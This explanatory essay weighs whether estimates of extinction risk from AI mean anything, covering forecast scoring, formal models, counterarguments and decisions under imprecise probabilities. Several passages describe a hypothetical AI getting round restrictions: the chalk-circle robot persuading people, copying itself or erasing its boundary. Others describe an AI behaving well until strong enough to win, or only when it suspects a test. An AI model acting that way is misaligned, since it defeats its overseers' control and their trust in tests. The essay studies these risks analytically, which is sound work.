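Published estimates of p(doom) run from well under 1 per cent to 99.99 per cent, and some critics think none of them means anything. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10 per cent "not unreasonable", also told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*.

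### Counting, theory and judgement

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most detailed case against these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, by deducing it from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

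Car insurers can estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they include, but that is accurate enough for their purposes. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried counting animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's base rates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on what is counted.

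A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists can calculate how often large impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

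The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts made this way, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number produced without a method is not such a reason. They accept that companies and private individuals may find these forecasts helpful, and they don't object in principle to putting a probability on an event that can happen only once.

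### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

We usually decide whose judgement to trust by looking at how their earlier forecasts turned out. Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, defines an event exactly, sets a deadline and waits to see whether it happens. This method cannot confirm a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it was right.

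Anyone who checks a forecast of human extinction will find that humanity survived, but survival is only slight evidence for the lower forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, your confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50 to about 53 per cent. Our survival so far is even weaker evidence about future AI, because no AI has yet been capable of taking over the world.

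A record on other questions doesn't help much either. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

Suppose a forecaster is scored by squared error and gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 events that are practically impossible. Together, these mistakes add only 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, to the forecaster's total error. Giving 60 per cent instead of 70 to one ordinary event that then happens adds 0.07. A forecaster could therefore overestimate every remote danger ten-thousandfold and still score better than a rival by predicting elections slightly more accurately.

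Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. If they forecast separate sets of events, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before we could be 95 per cent confident that the first would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. If both forecast the same events, much of the luck would cancel out, but even with the logarithmic score it would take roughly 100,000.

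The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0 per cent to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. In theory, though, such forecasters do best by reporting the average of the values they consider possible. If 1 in 10,000 and 10 per cent seem equally likely to be right, the average is about 5 per cent. That is the correct figure for someone that unsure, even though it looks inflated beside the lower value.

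The results of the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity support the sceptics' doubts about track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so we can't settle the argument by asking what the most accurate participants believed. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

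### What a model would need

A theory of AI risk would be useful even without a track record. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need to include to test the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this claim Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

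An example about a rocket illustrates their method. Alice points her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is about fuel. Kovarik and colleagues examine the argument for extinction in the same way.

| Step in the argument | What a model needs in order to test it |
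|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things like "human" and "harm" consist of simpler parts and are not ready-made labels |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can alter or dismantle nearly everything |
| Enough disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
| A powerful AI would get round any restriction | At least one of these: other agents react flexibly to the AI; it can copy itself; its restrictions are part of the world it acts in; that world can surprise its designers |

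To illustrate the last row, Kovarik and colleagues imagine people drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot that nobody had told to stay put, or rub out the chalk.

A useful model must also be an honest attempt to represent the real world. To prove anything with it, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy for each goal and show that it is the best, or close to it. This requirement conflicts with the others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe is so simple that anyone can find the best strategy by hand, but it has no other agents, copying or surprises, and its "people" are only a label on three bits. Nobody can calculate the best strategy in the real world, which has every feature in the table.

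Researchers could run experiments instead, but a realistic experiment might require building the kind of powerful AI that could cause the disaster. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that present scientific methods may be unable to show whether the danger is real. This suspicion is reasonable but unproven. They acknowledge that researchers might split the question into parts simple enough to study separately, and that models too complicated to solve could still be useful for experiments.

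### How many premises lack evidence

Splitting the argument into parts shows how much researchers would have to find out. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists more than a dozen gaps in the argument, most of them places where it depends on a quantity that nobody has measured.

One such amount is how close an AI's values must be to ours. People differ in their values, so some difference must be tolerable. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that lacks only our liking for novelty. Grace responds that leaving out the nose would ruin a picture of a face, but image models that learn from photographs hardly ever do that. They make smaller errors, and nobody knows whether small errors in values would be catastrophic.

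It is also unclear how much power intelligence brings. An average person today can do far more than a Stone Age genius, mostly because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person might therefore be very good at its job but unable to take over the world. However, a million copies of that AI working together would be more like a society, so AI's power depends partly on how many copies there are.

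Another question is how much easier a takeover would be for an AI than for a person. Grace uses her own wish for romance as an example. Owning the universe would presumably help, but trying to take it over would be an absurd way to find romance. For an AI, a takeover would have to be so much easier that it was the best available plan instead of an absurd one.

Grace also rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from ours, and they can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to kill everyone. There may be good reasons to treat AI differently, such as the fact that corporations consist of people, but the argument should include those reasons, and somebody should check them.

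Gaps in the argument don't refute it, and Grace thinks enough of these questions could have dangerous answers to make the risk a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. Some of the reassuring possibilities she raised look less likely than they did in 2022. For instance, she suggested that most demand might be for systems that simply turn an input into an output, but developers now sell agents that work on their own for long periods.

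### Deciding without a precise number

People who refuse to name a probability still have to decide what to do. Suppose a city council could spend $10 million to prevent a flood that would do $1 billion of damage. If the council cares only about money and decides against spending the $10 million, it is acting as if the chance of a flood is below 1 per cent, even if no councillor has mentioned a number. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to one-off events, including a Mars landing before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI.

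This is a good answer to the claim that such probabilities are meaningless, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the numbers lack evidence, because the council's implied 1 per cent could be as baseless as a stated one.

Someone who doesn't know enough to pick one probability can use a set of them, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. For example, they might say that the chance of extinction is between 1 and 50 per cent, then check whether each policy makes sense at both ends of that range.

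Suppose a $10 billion research programme would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is. Suppose also that a ten-year pause in AI development would, on its own, remove half the risk but delay medical advances that could have saved 100 million lives. The table counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

| | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lives the research saves on average | 8 million | 400 million |
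| Cost per life | $1,250 | $25 |
| **Fund the research?** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Lives the pause saves on average | 40 million | 2 billion |
| Lives lost through delayed medicine | 100 million | 100 million |
| **Pause?** | **No** | **Yes** |

The research is worth funding at either end of the range of estimates, so a government could approve it without settling the argument about p(doom). The pause is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 2.5 per cent, so people who disagree about it need to know whether the risk reaches that threshold, but they don't need a precise estimate. The threshold also depends on guesses, including how much of the risk the pause would remove. If it would remove only a tenth, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent.

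A government couldn't decide on the pause from a set of probabilities alone; it would also need a rule for using them. It could prepare for the worst value in the set, but then whoever supplied the most alarming number would decide the policy. It could take an average, but that would again reduce the set to a single number. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole spread of possible values because averages can mislead. The spread helps show what we don't know, but a decision still depends on the average, which is determined mostly by the highest values, as with Freitas-Groff's base rates.

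Narayanan and Kapoor warn about multiplying shaky probabilities by enormous losses. If those losses include everyone who might ever be born, almost any chance of extinction outweighs everything else, much as Pascal argued that even a slight chance of eternal happiness was reason enough to believe in God. In the table, counting 8 trillion future people would lower the threshold for the pause from 2.5 per cent to about 0.0025 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense under a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

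Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, where Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, agreed but thought that such policies should also help if the risk is high. He pointed out that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger is also a forecast about a situation nobody has seen. If the risk is 50 per cent, the research programme is a bargain, but it still leaves a 45 per cent chance of extinction, so a government that did nothing else would be making a terrible mistake.

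*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that we will develop, within a decade, technology we can't be confident of surviving. This is persuasive for research and inspections, which cost little compared with what is at stake, but less so for a long pause, which could lead to a great many deaths if the risk turned out to be low.

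Rough numbers can also help people see what they disagree about. Greenblatt and his commenter gave very different probabilities that AIs would care even slightly about people, which accounted for most of the gap between their estimates of extinction. The worried experts and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also began with a definite gap in their estimates to explain.

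An accurate forecast can still be useless. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been exactly right, but they hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would require different policies if the cause were automated warfare rather than AI takeover.

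### A newcomer's reasoning

Gowers made a small decision of this kind in 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped write the taxonomy of omnicides, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of an institute he was setting up for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Gowers agreed, although he was less worried than Tsimerman and did not consider himself an expert. He didn't know how worried he should be, and with so much at stake he wanted more people to think about it.

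Gowers justifies the institute by calculating that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives on average. This avoids estimating the chance of extinction, but it relies on a guess about how much mathematicians can help. The eight million figure also assumes that 0.1 per cent means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk were 1 per cent and mathematicians removed a thousandth of it, the figure would be about 80,000 lives. That would still be an excellent reason to sit on a panel, but it would not justify spending a country's entire science budget on one.

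Gowers finds it helpful to sort the arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people straight away, the next contains the standard replies, and above those are the replies to the replies. He doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular estimate. He asks only that people who dismiss the danger because of a bottom-layer objection find out how others have answered it.

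Gowers also admits that for some time he avoided the subject because he was afraid of being convinced. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it if he came to believe there was a 30 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within five years. Narayanan and Kapoor list several pressures that could push estimates up, such as worried people being more likely to join the field. The fear Gowers describes could keep other people's estimates down, because someone who avoids the arguments has no reason to change their mind.

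### Forecasts that people can check

People can score forecasts of events that might come before extinction, even if nobody can score a forecast of extinction itself. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of various harms. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6 per cent, with individual estimates from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The models also forecast smaller incidents caused by misaligned AI, and people may be able to check those forecasts against what happens.

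Researchers can also test forecasts of how a model will behave. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that uses a small test to predict how often a model will do something dangerous in a much larger deployment. When the method used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. This works well for asteroids, because small and large ones obey the same physics, but less well for AI, because a misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win. A long run of small accidents would be a warning, but the absence of accidents would be weaker evidence of safety.

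AI forecasters now match the best human ones on ordinary questions, but policy often depends on harder ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes forecasting what will happen *if* a law passes from forecasting what the law will cause. For example, governments might restrict AI only after a frightening accident. Worlds with restrictions would then tend to be more dangerous, even if the restrictions helped. The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game to test whether AIs can distinguish the two kinds of forecast. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing.

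Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since the 2022 tournament. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the best forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and that AI then solved one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most.

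### What should change an estimate

An observation should change an estimate only if it would be more or less likely in a world where people survive than in one where they don't. Several of the observations below come from Grace's descriptions of what the world might look like if each gap in the argument mattered.

| Question | Survival looks more likely if | Survival looks less likely if |
|---|---|---|
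| Do AIs seek power? | Capable AIs ignore real chances to gain it, even when they don't suspect a test | They take those chances, or hold back only when they suspect a test |
| Do they have the goals their developers intended? | Their goals stay close to the intended ones in unfamiliar situations | Unintended, long-term goals keep appearing as models improve |
| Does concern for people last? | It survives further training and the AI's own reflection | It fades as models become more capable |
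| How much can intelligence achieve? | Superhuman AIs still struggle to manipulate people or carry out large plans | Groups of AIs outperform whole industries or governments |
| Do AIs depend on people? | Mines, factories and power stations still need human workers | Machines can build and maintain one another without help |
| Do governments respond to warnings? | Serious accidents lead to limits that work | Serious accidents change little |

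Evidence that AIs don't seek power lowers the estimated probability of a takeover. Evidence that their concern for people lasts also raises the estimated probability that people would survive a takeover, which surveys hardly cover.

Bad behaviour should usually change an estimate more than good behaviour, because a dangerous AI that was waiting for a chance to do harm would also behave well. Suppose a safe AI would pass a test 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 95 per cent of the time. If you initially think an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a pass should raise your confidence that it is safe from 50 to only 51 per cent, while a failure should lower it to 17 per cent. Researchers can make a pass more informative by designing tests that a dangerous AI would often fail, but they would first need to know what a dangerous AI would do.
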